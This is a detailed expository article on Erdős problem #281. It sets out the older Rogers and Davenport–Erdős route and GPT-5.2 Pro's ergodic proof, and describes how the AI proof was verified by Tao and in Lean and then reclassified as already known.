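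Rogers' theorem says which remainders cover the least. The remainders that cover the most have no comparably simple description, as Cambie (2025), in *Proving it is impossible; on Erdős problem #278*, shows with lists that consist of 3 and some of its multiples 3p, where p is prime. Take 3, 6, 15 and 21. The zero choice leaves 2/3 of the integers, because the last three moduli remove nothing new. To remove as much as possible, we use the class 0 (mod 3) and then divide the other three classes between 1 (mod 3) and 2 (mod 3). The best division puts the class modulo 6 in one and the classes modulo 15 and 21 in the other, which leaves

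> 1/3 × (1/2 + 4/5 × 6/7) = 83/210,

or about 40 percent. In general, the best division makes the two terms in the bracket as nearly equal as possible, and finding it means searching through the ways to split the primes into two groups. If the same modulus may appear more than once, even deciding whether some choice covers every integer is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

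### The Davenport–Erdős theorem

Let M be the set of positive integers that are multiples of at least one modulus in an infinite list, and let M_k be the set of multiples of the first k moduli. M_k is periodic and has density 1 − d_k(0). These densities increase with k, so they have a limit, which we can call c. Since M contains every M_k, its lower density is at least c. The theorem says that it is exactly c:

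> lower density of M = logarithmic density of M = limit of (1 − d_k(0)).

The logarithmic density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the sum of 1/m over its members m up to N, divided by log N. It can exist when the ordinary density doesn't. For example, the integers that begin with the digit 1 have no ordinary density, but their logarithmic density is log 2/log 10, or about 0.301. Part of the theorem is that the logarithmic density exists for every set of multiples.

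Solving Problem #281 requires only that the lower density of M equals c. Under the hypothesis, U(0) has density 0, so M has density 1. Its lower density is then also 1, so c = 1 and d_k(0) tends to 0.

To prove this equality, we choose a positive integer at random, with smaller integers more likely than larger ones. For s > 1, the sum ζ(s) of n^(−s) over all positive integers n is finite, so we can choose n with probability n^(−s)/ζ(s). We write P_s(B) for the probability that the chosen integer lies in a set B. Unlike density, P_s is countably additive.

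As s falls towards 1, P_s becomes a good substitute for density. We can write n^(−s) as the sum of the differences N^(−s) − (N + 1)^(−s) over all N ≥ n. If we collect the terms with the same N, P_s(B) becomes a weighted average of the shares of B among the integers from 1 to N, for N = 1, 2, 3, .... The weight of the Nth share is

> N × (N^(−s) − (N + 1)^(−s)) / ζ(s).

The weights add up to 1. As s decreases to 1, ζ(s) grows without bound, so each weight tends to 0 and only the shares for large N matter in the limit. Every limit point of P_s(B) therefore lies between the lower and upper densities of B, and if B has a density, P_s(B) tends to it.

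Since n^(−s) is the product of p^(−s) over the prime factors p of n, counted with multiplicity, the exponents of different primes in the random integer are independent. The exponent of p is at least j with probability p^(−js), which rises as s falls. For instance, the random integer is even with probability 1/4 when s = 2 and about 0.467 when s = 1.1.

We can choose the exponents so that none of them decreases when s is lowered. For each prime p, draw a random number u_p between 0 and 1, and let the exponent of p be the largest j for which u_p ≤ p^(−js). This gives the exponents the right probabilities. For s > 1, the sum of p^(−s) over the primes is finite, so with probability 1 only finitely many exponents are above 0, and the product of the prime powers is an ordinary integer. Now keep the numbers u_p fixed and lower s. No exponent decreases, so the new integer is a multiple of the old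 one, and therefore of any n_i that divides the old one.

P_s(M_k) therefore never falls as s decreases to 1, and it tends to the density of M_k. So for every s > 1,

> P_s(M_k) ≤ 1 − d_k(0) ≤ c.

The multiples of 6, 10 and 15 have density 4/15, or about 0.267. Their probability is 0.040 at s = 2, 0.105 at s = 1.5, 0.222 at s = 1.1 and 0.262 at s = 1.01.

Since P_s is countably additive, P_s(M) is the limit of P_s(M_k) as k grows, so it is also at most c for every s > 1. It is also a weighted average, over N, of the share of positive integers up to N that lie in M. As s falls to 1, the weight shifts to large N, so the limit inferior of P_s(M) is at least the lower density of M. The lower density is therefore at most c. We already know that it is at least c, so it equals c.

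The DeepSeek output wrongly exchanged two limits. This proof also exchanges two limits, but the exchange is valid because P_s(M_k) never falls as k grows or as s decreases. Each limit is therefore a least upper bound, and taking two least upper bounds in either order gives the same number.

The same argument shows that P_s(M) tends to c as s falls to 1. In 1936 Davenport and Erdős used a theorem of G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood to turn limits of this kind into logarithmic densities. They published an elementary proof in 1951.

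### A list whose multiples have no density

The theorem gives the lower density of M because M may have no ordinary density. Abram Besicovitch constructed a list for which M has none in 1934. Erdős recalled more than 60 years later that the result had been a great surprise.

An example uses long blocks of consecutive moduli. Each block consists of the integers from T + 1 to 2T for some large number T. Each modulus is a multiple of itself, so at least half of the integers up to 2T are in M. The example works because the density of all the multiples of the moduli in a block is close to 0 for large T, even though the reciprocals of these moduli add up to about 0.69.

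The density is so low because the multiples overlap heavily. A typical integer has about log log T prime factors no larger than T. A typical modulus from the block and a typical large integer each have about that many, so their product has about twice the usual number. Few integers have that many, so most of the products repeat the same few integers. The estimates that Filaseta and colleagues quote imply that the density falls slowly, roughly like (log T)^(−0.086), apart from a further factor involving log log T.

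We can choose T_1 so large that the multiples of the first block have density below 1/10, then a much larger T_2 for which the multiples of the second block have density below 1/100, and continue in the same way. After any finite number of blocks, the multiples of those blocks together have density less than 1/10 + 1/100 + ... = 1/9. By the Davenport–Erdős theorem, the lower density of M is therefore at most 1/9. But for every j, at least half of the integers up to 2T_j are in M, so its upper density is at least 1/2.

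The earlier example of an uncovered set without a density needed no overlaps, because each integer in its blocks had its own huge modulus. When all remainders are zero, a modulus deletes only its multiples, so an integer in a block is deleted only if the list contains one of its divisors. The density can then stay low only if the sets of multiples overlap.

Such a list fails the hypothesis of problem #281, because if every residue is chosen to be 0, the integers left uncovered have upper density at least 8/9. Under the hypothesis, M has density 1, so its lower and upper densities agree.

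### Why the theorem fails for other remainders

The Davenport–Erdős theorem does not extend to every choice of residues. The moduli 4, 16, 64, ... with the residues 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, ... are a counterexample. These classes cover every positive integer, so the covered set has lower density 1, but for every k the first k classes cover less than a third of the integers. If the theorem did hold for every choice of residues, it would solve problem #281 for each choice separately, and compactness would then give the uniform bound.

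The proof above breaks down at the step with the exponents. If an integer is a multiple of n_i, any multiple of it is too, but an integer in another congruence class can leave that class when multiplied. For example, 1 is in the class 1 (mod 16), but its multiples 2 and 3 are not.

As a result, a finite stage can have a probability larger than its density. The class 1 (mod 16) has density 1/16, but at s = 2 the integer 1 alone has probability 1/ζ(2) = 6/π², about 0.61, so the class has at least that probability. For the full list of powers of 4, the covered set has probability 1 under P_s for every s, although the densities at the finite stages stay below 1/3.

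Whether the part of the theorem about logarithmic density extends to other remainders is a separate question, and *Erdős Problems* listed a version of it as open in March 2026. In that version, one may delete any number of classes for each modulus, and the question is whether the remaining set must have a logarithmic density. According to the catalogue, Davenport and Erdős settled the case where only the multiples are deleted.

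For problem #281, Rogers' theorem avoids these difficulties because it compares only finite stages. The only infinite set whose density matters is U(0), and the Davenport–Erdős theorem applies to it.

### Why Erdős and others missed this route

The theorem of C. A. Rogers first appeared on pages 242–244 of *Sequences*, a 1966 monograph by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth. Rogers never published it separately. A footnote in the book describes it as "unpublished; communicated to the authors by Professor Rogers". In a blog post of 19 January 2026 titled *Rogers' theorem on sieving*, Tao reported finding only three citations of it, from 1996, 2007 and 2008. As far as he could tell, the result was not available online, which he thought could explain why few papers cite it and why it was unfamiliar to AI tools.

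The 2007 citation is in the paper by Filaseta and four colleagues, who proved several conjectures of Erdős, Graham and John Selfridge about covering systems. They thank Gérald Tenenbaum for telling them about Rogers' theorem. According to Tao, these five specialists didn't know the theorem when they wrote the paper, and he didn't know it before KoishiChan's comment.

Erdős had more reason than most to know both theorems. He had proved one with Davenport, and the book by Halberstam and Roth uses the other, Rogers' theorem, mainly to simplify the proof of another of Erdős's results. Yet he and Graham printed problem #281 as an open question in 1980, fourteen years after the book came out. When Tao wrote to Tenenbaum about this, Tenenbaum suggested that the formulation might have been "altered in some way", in which case the printed question may not be the one Erdős and Graham meant to ask.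 Tao thought the obscurity of Rogers' theorem was a more likely explanation, and that Erdős might not have recalled it while he and Graham were preparing their long list of problems.

Another question in the same book supports Tao's explanation. Cambie recounts that on page 28 Erdős and Graham ask how much of the integers a given finite set of moduli can cover, and whether they cover the least when all the remainders a_i are equal. This is now problem #278. Setting every remainder to t shifts the multiples by t and leaves the density unchanged, so the second part of the question is whether Rogers' theorem is true. Erdős and Graham probably wouldn't have asked this if they had remembered the theorem. The wording of problem #281 may still have been changed, but we don't need to assume it was.

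Before KoishiChan's comment, Tao had suggested a different reason why the problem had stayed open. He thought that the usual methods for covering congruences looked relevant but were not, and that specialists in those methods could have overestimated the problem's difficulty because the right tools came from ergodic theory. That explanation fits GPT-5.2 Pro's proof, but the older route needs no ergodic theory. Rogers' theorem is about congruence classes, and its proof uses little more than the Chinese remainder theorem, which Erdős used throughout his work on covering systems. Erdős and Graham lacked one lemma for this route, and they had listed it themselves as a question.

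R. J. Simpson answered that question in 1986, in a paper on exact coverings of the integers that didn't refer to Rogers. According to the catalogue's entry for *Problem #278*, he found a formula for the smallest share the classes can cover. The formula is 1 minus the inclusion–exclusion sum that Heilbronn had used in 1937 for the share the multiples leave uncovered. From 1986 on, a mathematician could find both results in journals without knowing of Rogers or the 1966 book.

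In February 2026, Hesseling and Ramírez extended Rogers' theorem in *Duffin–Schaeffer examples, real residue systems, and Bohr-set primes*. They replaced the integers in each class with short intervals on the real line and allowed the remainders to be any real numbers. They proved that the intervals cover the smallest total length when all the remainders are 0, if each interval has length 1, 1/2, 1/4 or a higher power of 1/2.

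For intervals of length 1, Hesseling and Ramírez start with whole-number remainders, where Rogers' theorem applies directly. They then allow halves, quarters and so on. At each stage, they move all the intervals with newly allowed remainders together, either left or right, until their remainders belong to the previous stage. The covered length changes linearly during this movement, so it doesn't increase in one of the two directions. Continuity extends the result to all real remainders. They use the result to study how closely fractions can approximate real numbers, and leave open whether the theorem holds for intervals of other lengths.

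## What each of the two proofs gives that the other does not

Both proofs first get from the infinite list to its finite stages, and then to a single k that works for every residue choice. They use different theorems for each step:

| Step | GPT-5.2 Pro's proof | Proof from the older theorems |
|---|---|---|
| From the infinite list to its finite stages | Shifting: d_k(a) tends to 0 for each a | Davenport–Erdős theorem: d_k(0) tends to 0 |
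| To one k for every residue choice | Dini's theorem | Rogers' theorem |

We can combine the shifting argument with Rogers' theorem, and then we only need to apply the shifting argument to the zero choice. We cannot combine the Davenport–Erdős theorem with Dini's theorem, because Dini's theorem requires d_k(a) to tend to 0 for every a, and the Davenport–Erdős theorem gives this only for the zero choice.

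### A proof that combines the two

For a profinite integer x, write −x for the residue choice whose remainder modulo each n_i is that of −x.

1. An integer m is in U(−x) exactly when x + m is a multiple of none of the moduli, which means that x + m is in F(0). By the hypothesis, U(−x) has density 0 for every x.
2. Let δ be the measure of F(0). As in steps 3 and 4 of GPT-5.2 Pro's proof, the upper densities of the sets U(−x) have average at least δ. They are all 0, so δ = 0, and d_k(0) tends to 0.
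3. Given ε > 0, choose k with d_k(0) < ε. By Rogers' theorem, d_k(a) ≤ d_k(0) < ε for every residue choice a.

This proof uses the hypothesis only for residue choices whose remainders all come from one profinite integer. For the moduli 2 and 4, these are four of the eight possible choices.

The combined proof also shows how the shifting argument and the Davenport–Erdős theorem are related. For any list of moduli, the shifting argument shows that U(−x) has upper density δ for almost every x, but it doesn't identify any exceptions. The Davenport–Erdős theorem shows that x = 0 is not an exception.

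By Birkhoff's theorem, U(x) has an ordinary density for almost every profinite shift x, but x = 0 can be an exception. In the earlier example with long blocks of consecutive moduli, U(0) has no density, although more than 8/9 of the integers remain at every finite stage. For almost every shift of the same classes, the remaining set has density at least 8/9.

### How much of the hypothesis each proof needs

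The older proof needs density 0 only for U(0), the zero choice, so Erdős and Graham could have assumed just that and the answer would still have been yes. From this assumption the proof derives the uniform bound, which implies that U(a) has density 0 for every a. A list therefore satisfies the hypothesis of problem #281 exactly when it is a Behrend sequence, meaning that the multiples of its members have density 1.

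GPT-5.2 Pro's proof doesn't give this stronger result. If we know only that U(0) has density 0, the shifting argument cannot rule out that x = 0 is one of the exceptions.

However, the shifting argument applies to each choice of remainders separately, even if the list fails the hypothesis. For any list and any a, d_k(a) tends to 0 if and only if almost every profinite shift of a leaves a set of density 0. For example, the list of even numbers fails the hypothesis, but d_k(a) tends to 0 for the well-chosen remainders described earlier, and every shift of those remainders also leaves a set of density 0. For this list, Rogers' theorem gives only d_k(a) ≤ 1/2.

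"Almost every shift of a given choice" and "almost every choice" are different conditions, as the even moduli show. Suppose we pick a remainder for each even modulus independently and at random. A given integer survives the first k classes with probability (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/6) ... (1 − 1/(2k)), which tends to 0. Since there are only countably many integers, almost every choice covers all of them. But the list has no uniform bound for any ε below 1/2, because every shift of the zero choice leaves half of the integers uncovered. The remainders in such a shift must be consistent with one another, and independent random remainders are consistent with probability 0.

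### Finding k

Dini's theorem shows that a uniform bound exists but gives no value for it. We could find the smallest one by testing k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the theorem guarantees that this search ends, but at each stage we would have to compare all n_1 × n_2 × ... × n_k choices of remainders.

Rogers' theorem makes these comparisons unnecessary, because it implies that d_k(0) is the largest density any choice leaves after k classes. The smallest uniform bound for ε is therefore the first k with d_k(0) < ε. For the products of two distinct primes, which begin 6, 10, 14, 15, the values of d_k(0) are 5/6, 23/30, 51/70 (about 0.729) and 73/105 (about 0.695). So k = 4 is the smallest uniform bound for ε = 0.7, and finding it doesn't require checking all 12,600 choices of the first four remainders.

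Neither proof gives a k that depends only on ε, because no such k exists. For every y, the list of all primes greater than y satisfies the hypothesis, but its first k classes leave uncovered a set of integers with density greater than (1 − 1/y)^k. For any fixed k, this bound is close to 1 when y is large enough.

### From the number line to a grid

The question can also be asked about the grid of integer pairs (x, y). A sublattice of index n is a set of pairs that is closed under addition and subtraction and has exactly n different shifted copies, which together fill the grid without overlapping. For example, the pairs with x even form a sublattice of index 2, whose other shifted copy is the set of pairs with x odd. The density of a set of pairs is the limit, as N grows, of its share of the N² pairs with both coordinates from 1 to N.

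Suppose we have an infinite list of sublattices, each with a finite index greater than 1, and that whenever we choose one shifted copy of each, the pairs left uncovered have density 0. The model's argument shows that for every ε > 0 there is then a single k such that, whichever copies we choose, the pairs left uncovered by the first k copies have density less than ε.

The proof replaces the profinite integers with pairs of profinite integers. A sublattice of index n contains every pair whose coordinates are both multiples of n, so whether a pair lies in a given copy of the sublattice depends only on its coordinates modulo n. Each copy therefore extends to the profinite pairs, where it has measure 1/n. Adding a profinite pair moves each copy of a sublattice onto a copy of the same sublattice.

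Fix a choice of copies. Let F be the set of profinite pairs that none of them contains, and let δ be its measure, which is the limit of the densities left uncovered at the finite stages. For a profinite pair t, let A_N(t) be the share of the pairs m in the N-by-N square for which t + m is in F. These m are the pairs left uncovered when we shift every copy by −t. For each m, the set of t with t + m in F has measure δ, so the average of A_N(t) over all t is δ. By the reverse Fatou lemma, for some t the uncovered set has upper density at least δ. By hypothesis this upper density is 0, so δ = 0.

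Each sublattice has only finitely many copies, so the space of all choices is compact. The densities at the finite stages are continuous on this space and decrease to 0, so Dini's theorem gives a single k that works for every choice. The same proof works for triples of integers and in higher dimensions.

The version with Birkhoff's theorem needs a small change because the theorem is about repeating one map, while a grid has two, one for each coordinate. A more general theorem of Elon Lindenstrauss, stated as background in *Sarnak's Program for Erdős Sieves. Part II* (Araújo, 2026), covers averages over growing finite sets I_1, I_2, ... that satisfy two conditions. First, shifting I_N by a fixed amount must change only a share of it that tends to zero as N grows. Second, the number of differences between members of I_N and members of earlier sets must be at most a fixed constant times the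 size of I_N. N × N squares satisfy both conditions, since a fixed shift affects only pairs near the edge, and the differences lie in a square of side 2N − 2, which contains fewer than 4N² pairs.

### Both older theorems fail in the grid

Rogers' theorem fails for the three sublattices "x even", "y even" and "x + y even". Only the parities of x and y matter, and each of the four combinations accounts for a quarter of the grid:

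| x, y | In "x even" | In "y even" | In "x + y even" | In "x + y odd" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | yes | yes | yes | no |
| even, odd | yes | no | no | yes |
| odd, even | no | yes | no | yes |
| odd, odd | no | no | yes | no |

The three unshifted sublattices cover every pair, so they leave density 0 uncovered. If we replace the third with its shifted copy, "x + y odd", the pairs with both coordinates odd remain uncovered, and these have density 1/4. This is the reverse of what Rogers' theorem would require. In *On the Herzog-Schönheim Conjecture for Uniform Covers of Groups*, Sun (2004) reports that M. J. Tomkinson answered a question of Sun's in 1991 with a counterexample in the group of these four parity combinations.

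In the grid, it is therefore not enough to assume that the unshifted sublattices leave a set of density 0 uncovered. For an infinite example, we can add to the three sublattices the pairs whose coordinates are both multiples of 3, then of 9, of 27 and so on. The first three unshifted sublattices cover the whole grid, but if we replace "x + y even" with "x + y odd", they leave a quarter of it uncovered. The added sublattices have indices 9, 81, 729 and so on. Remainders modulo powers of 3 are independent of parity, so these sublattices remove at most 1/9 + 1/81 + ... = 1/8 of that quarter. At least 7/32 of the grid remains uncovered at every finite stage.

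The Davenport–Erdős theorem also fails in the grid. We can list all the integer pairs (a, b) other than (0, 0) and, for the jth one, choose a new prime M greater than 10^j, |a| and |b|. The pairs (x, y) for which bx − ay is a multiple of M form a sublattice of index M that contains (a, b). Together these unshifted sublattices cover the grid, but their densities add up to less than 1/10 + 1/100 + ... = 1/9, so any finite number of them leave more than 8/9 of the grid uncovered.

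A sublattice can have a huge index and still contain a short vector. This cannot happen with the multiples of an integer, because a nonzero multiple of n is at least n in absolute value. *Sarnak's Program for Erdős Sieves. Part I* (Araújo, 2026) gives the example of the integer pairs whose first coordinate is a multiple of k, which form a sublattice of index k that always contains (0, 1). The paper contrasts such sublattices with the ideals of the ring of integers in a number field, whose smallest nonzero member grows like a fixed root of the index.

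Rogers' theorem does hold in the grid if we treat each pair (x, y) as the complex number x + yi and allow only sublattices that are ideals. The numbers with x + y even form an ideal because they are the multiples of 1 + i. The numbers with x even do not form an ideal, since i is among them but i × i = −1 is not. Ideals factor uniquely in this number system, so the analogue of Rogers' theorem holds for them by Kucheriaviy's criterion. Kucheriaviy also shows that whenever the analogue fails for the ideals of an order, some set of three ideals violates it.

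For arbitrary sublattices, Sun proves a weaker bound. Shifted copies of sublattices cover a proportion of the grid at least as large as the density of the integers divisible by at least one of their indices. The three sublattices above all have index 2, so any choice of copies covers at least half of the grid. For the integers, Sun's bound is Rogers' theorem, so Sun's paper contains another published proof of that theorem. The paper also cites Rogers, but it is not among the three citations Tao found. Sun adds that R. J. Simpson's 1986 proof of the same theorem was wrong, whereas Kucheriaviy credits Simpson with an independent proof.

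Sun's bound is a partial substitute for the older route. If the indices form a Behrend sequence, the list of sublattices has a uniform bound for every ε. Some lists have uniform bounds even though their indices do not form a Behrend sequence. One example uses the first prime above each power of 4 (5, 17, 67, 257 and so on) and includes, for each such prime p, all p + 1 sublattices of index p. Modulo p, the copies we choose are lines in p + 1 different directions in a p-by-p square, and any two cross exactly once. The first line covers p points, the second adds at least p − 1, the third at least p − 2, and so on. Together they cover at least p(p + 1)/2 of the p² points, which is more than half.

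Different primes are independent, so the copies for the first seven primes leave less than 1/128 of the grid uncovered, whichever copies we choose. But the reciprocals of these primes add up to less than 1/3, so the coverage that Sun's theorem guarantees is less than a third of the grid.

### How different the proofs are

After KoishiChan pointed out the older proof, Tao still called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof "rather different" from it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* repeats this judgement but adds that earlier proofs may have influenced the model's answer.

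The grid is good evidence that Tao was right. If the model's proof were just the older one restated, it would also break down there. Both proofs replace density with a countably additive probability. The model's proof uses Haar measure, and the proof of the Davenport–Erdős theorem given earlier uses random positive integers. They have little else in common. The Davenport–Erdős argument relies on the fact that a multiple of a multiple is a multiple, which is true only for the zero choice, while the shifting argument works the same way for every residue choice.

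The model's proof differs from the older one, but all its ingredients are standard in ergodic theory. Tao assessed the problem as "safely within reach of a competent combinatorial ergodic theorist", though he expected that moving it into an ergodic setting would take some thought. The two papers by Araújo show how familiar that setting is. They remove arbitrary congruence classes modulo infinitely many ideals and shift the classes by the points of a compact group, as in the model's second step. They build on Peter Sarnak's notes about the squarefree integers, which many mathematicians had already extended.

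Araújo's theorems don't include problem #281, because they require the ideals to be pairwise coprime and the densities of the removed classes to have a finite sum. For the integers, with one class for each modulus, every list of moduli that meets these conditions fails the hypothesis of #281. The theorems do help determine which shifts are exceptions, a question that the model's proof leaves open. Araújo shows that the uncovered set has the expected density exactly when the upper density of the part newly removed by the classes after the Lth tends to 0 as L grows.

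One of Araújo's examples removes 1 (mod 4), 5 (mod 9), 9 (mod 25), 13 (mod 49) and so on, with the squares of the primes as moduli. However many classes we skip at the start, the rest still contain all but finitely many of the numbers 1, 5, 9, 13, ..., which make up a quarter of the positive integers. But the class 1 (mod 4) has already removed those numbers, so the later classes remove very little else, and the uncovered set has the expected density, 6/π².

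## How the proof was obtained, checked and reclassified

Neel Somani, who obtained GPT-5.2 Pro's proof, is a software engineer, former quantitative researcher and startup founder. He wanted a baseline for where language models can solve open mathematical problems and where they struggle, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*. The weekend before he tried #281, he had pasted a different Erdős problem into ChatGPT, left it for 15 minutes and come back to a full solution.

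### From open problem to known result

On 14 January 2026, the catalogue's entry for #281 still contained no solution, only a few simple observations, such as the case of pairwise coprime moduli.

Somani gave the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro on 17 January, according to Okonkwo, and the model worked on it for 41 minutes. A reader who commented on the result thought Somani had pasted in the problem word for word. If so, the prompt contained no hint about which method to use.

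The wording of such prompts can matter. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving batches of Erdős problems to language models in December 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make the problems sound easier than they were. The catalogue's statement of #281 is only a question about whether the conclusion is true, so a prompt that copies it doesn't reveal that the problem is open.

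On the problem's forum page, Terence Tao wrote that the method impressed him less than the absence of errors. He singled out the interchange of limits and the order of quantifiers, which he thought earlier generations of language models would almost certainly have got wrong. DeepSeek's answer to the same prompt did get the interchange of limits wrong.

Tao keeps a wiki page of AI contributions to Erdős problems. He first listed #281 under problems with no known earlier solution and called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" so far. By 18 January, KoishiChan and Tao had found that the result follows from the two older theorems, and Tao moved #281 to the section for problems that turn out to have an earlier human solution.

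The reclassification didn't cast doubt on the proof. Problem #333, about sums of sets of integers, had more clearly been solved before. Barreto posted an AI proof of it early on Christmas morning 2025, believing it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto called the experience "gut-wrenching" and asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully.

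Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve #728, a problem about divisibility, by 4 January 2026. Tao wrote that AI had solved it more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. As far as he and others knew, the result was not in the literature, although they found similar results with similar proofs. He added that in most previous cases somebody had later found an existing solution, which is also what happened with #281.

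The classification matters more for judging what mathematics gained than for judging what the model can do. Combining the two older theorems answers #281 in a few lines, so the new proof settled little that was not already within reach. But GPT-5.2 Pro found and carried out a longer argument, and the existence of the shorter one doesn't make that any easier.

### How people and programs checked the proof

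Tao checked the proof by hand before a computer-checked version existed. His combinatorial version, described earlier, was a stronger test than reading the original. To go unnoticed, an error in how the model applied Birkhoff's theorem would have had to reappear in an argument that doesn't use the theorem.

Other people asked language models to check the proof. Okonkwo reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro accepted it. This verdict was correct but weak evidence at the time, because Claude Opus had accepted the false DeepSeek argument as equivalent to the valid one. GPT-5.2 Pro wrongly flagged a gap in the second step. A model's approval or objection could direct a reader to a particular line, but somebody still had to work through it.

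Price filters solutions by giving each one to a fresh copy of the chatbot, asking it to look for mistakes, and repeating this until he has something that looks workable. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the result, so Barreto helps him find mathematicians who will.

The proof of #281 is short, and a specialist could check it within a day. Some of what people now submit is longer and harder to check. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue, told Quanta Magazine about papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI has produced the proof, checked it and written the text. He said that no human has read them or will read them.

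### The Lean version

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. The Lean version of #281 was made with two AI tools, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and the startup Harmonic's Aristotle, which writes proofs in Lean. Barreto had also used Aristotle to check the solution of #728.

A proof in Lean starts from a formal statement of the theorem. A small program called the kernel checks that each later step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The check is the same no matter who or what wrote the steps, so the kernel would have rejected any mistake Aristotle or Gemini made in the argument. Lean also reports whether a proof contains gaps or relies on extra axioms, so a reader can rule those out without following the mathematics.

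The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement means what Erdős and Graham asked. For #281, a small slip in the statement can change the theorem completely:

| Slip in the formal statement | Result |
|---|---|
| k may depend on the residue choice a | A true but weaker theorem |
| The hypothesis requires U(a) to be empty, not just to have density 0 | A true but useless theorem, because no list of moduli greater than 1 satisfies the hypothesis |
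| The hypothesis covers only the residue choice a that appears in the conclusion | A false statement |

The first slip reverses the quantifiers that make the bound uniform. Lean would accept a correct proof of this weaker theorem, but deriving the uniform bound from it takes a further compactness argument. The second slip produces a hypothesis that no list satisfies, because the zero choice never removes the integer 1 and so U(0) is never empty. Any conclusion follows from such a hypothesis, and Lean would accept a proof in a line or two. The third slip makes the theorem claim that d_k(a) tends to 0 whenever U(a) has density 0. The earlier example with powers of 4 disproves this, so Lean gives some protection against the slip because nobody could complete the proof.

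The definition of density needs the same care. A Lean function returns a value for every input, so a definition of density as a number must assign one even to sets that have no density. If that value were 0, then U(0) in the earlier example with long blocks of consecutive moduli, which has no density, would count as having density 0, even though more than 8/9 of the integers remain at every finite stage.

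The theorem would still be true under this definition, but some proofs of it would fail. By Birkhoff's theorem, almost every profinite shift of the zero choice leaves a set with a true density of at least 8/9, so the list still fails the hypothesis. The reverse Fatou lemma is no longer enough, because it gives a set with positive upper density that might have no density, and the definition would then assign it 0. The proof from the older theorems fails for the same reason, since the hypothesis would no longer guarantee that the multiples of the moduli have density 1. A formal statement avoids this problem if it directly requires the uncovered fraction of the integers up to N to tend to 0.

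Measuring density over the integers from 1 to N or over those from −N to N makes no difference, because changing the sign of every remainder reflects the uncovered set about 0, and the hypothesis covers both the original remainders and the negated ones.

Even when a formal statement is faithful, people still have to settle some questions. Gérald Tenenbaum suspected that the wording of #281 had changed at some point, which raises the question of what Erdős and Graham meant to ask. A proof checker can't determine that. For #728, Tao specified that the solution was in the spirit of the problem as the site's community had reconstructed it. Erdős sometimes stated his questions ambiguously, so Bloom often has to decide which version of a problem is the sensible one. A proof in Lean also doesn't show that a result is new, so KoishiChan's comment had no bearing on whether Lean's kernel would accept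 the proof of #281.

Whoever writes a Lean proof may also fill a gap or replace a step in the original text, so the Lean proof establishes the theorem but doesn't necessarily show that every sentence of the original was right. Tao's check complements it because he checked the model's own argument.

### Whether the model could have recalled the answer

GPT-5.2 Pro was probably not repeating the older solution. As far as Tao could tell, Rogers' theorem was not available online, and nobody is known to have applied it to #281 before KoishiChan. The model's proof uses neither of the two older theorems, and it also works for the grid of integer pairs, where both theorems fail.

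It is harder to rule out that the model had seen a similar proof. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can search it. Someone might have proved an equivalent statement about compact groups without mentioning Erdős or covering congruences. Tao and the forum's readers didn't know of such a proof, which is some evidence against one, since they found the older route within about a day. But Rogers' theorem had been in print for 60 years and was still unfamiliar to leading specialists, so a failure to find an earlier proof is not strong evidence that none exists.

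The model may also have used material from the web. In Somani's test the weekend before, ChatGPT found a 2013 post in which the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies solved a similar problem. It then produced a proof that differed from Elkies' in important ways and covered more of Erdős's question. A similar search for #281 could have found the standard facts about Haar measure and ergodic averages, but probably not a solution, since the catalogue didn't have one.

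The ingredients of the proof are standard, so the model drew on methods it had learned from other people's work. The proof still required recognising that these methods apply to this problem, choosing the right group and handling the limits correctly. Human mathematicians get credit for this kind of work, which is different from remembering the answer.

Erdős problem #1196, which Price solved with a later version of ChatGPT, followed a similar pattern. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of integers in which no member divides another. Tao said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that everyone who had worked on the problem began with much the same sequence of moves. The model took a different route, using a formula that was well known in related parts of mathematics but that nobody had thought to apply to this problem. Its raw proof was poorly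 written, and an expert had to work out what it meant.

Researchers can reduce the problem of recall by choosing test questions in advance. Epoch AI (2026) has built a benchmark from 68 Erdős problems with no known solution as of August 2026, and argues that a model whose training data ends before then cannot have learned a solution. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out any problem solved before the model's training data ends.

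The precaution is sensible, but the inference is slightly too strong. In mid-January 2026, #281 would also have counted as a problem with no known solution, although the two theorems that settle it had been in print since 1966. Problem #333 still appeared open 48 years after Erdős published the answer. A forgotten solution could therefore still be in the training data, though this is less likely for problems whose literature many people and models have already searched.

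### How often such attempts succeed

On 17 January, the day Somani submitted #281, Tao (2026) warned on Mastodon about judging AI tools by their successes. People who try a model on an open problem and make no progress have little reason to report it, and few people share such reports when they do appear. Publicly known results are therefore heavily skewed towards successes.

Tao recommended *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that records failures as well as successes. Most of the attempts in it came from GPT-5.2 Pro. From this record, he put the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open at the time, that would mean 6 to 12 solutions, or a few more. He considered this impressive, but the successes were mostly among the easiest problems, and he saw no sign yet that a typical Erdős problem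 was within reach.

The rate depends on how one counts solutions. In the database, "solved" means only that the model claimed to have a solution. Reviewers then add labels such as "incorrect", "trivial", "known" for a result already in the literature, and "technicality" for an answer that fits the wording but misses the intended problem. The proof of #281 is hard to describe with a single label. The result follows from known theorems, so one could call it known, but the proof is correct and apparently new.

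Even with a low success rate, a model can produce a steady stream of headlines if people try it on enough problems. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 problems has a 63 percent chance of solving at least one. At 2 percent, the chance is 87 percent. A reader who hears only about the solved problem can't tell how many others were tried.

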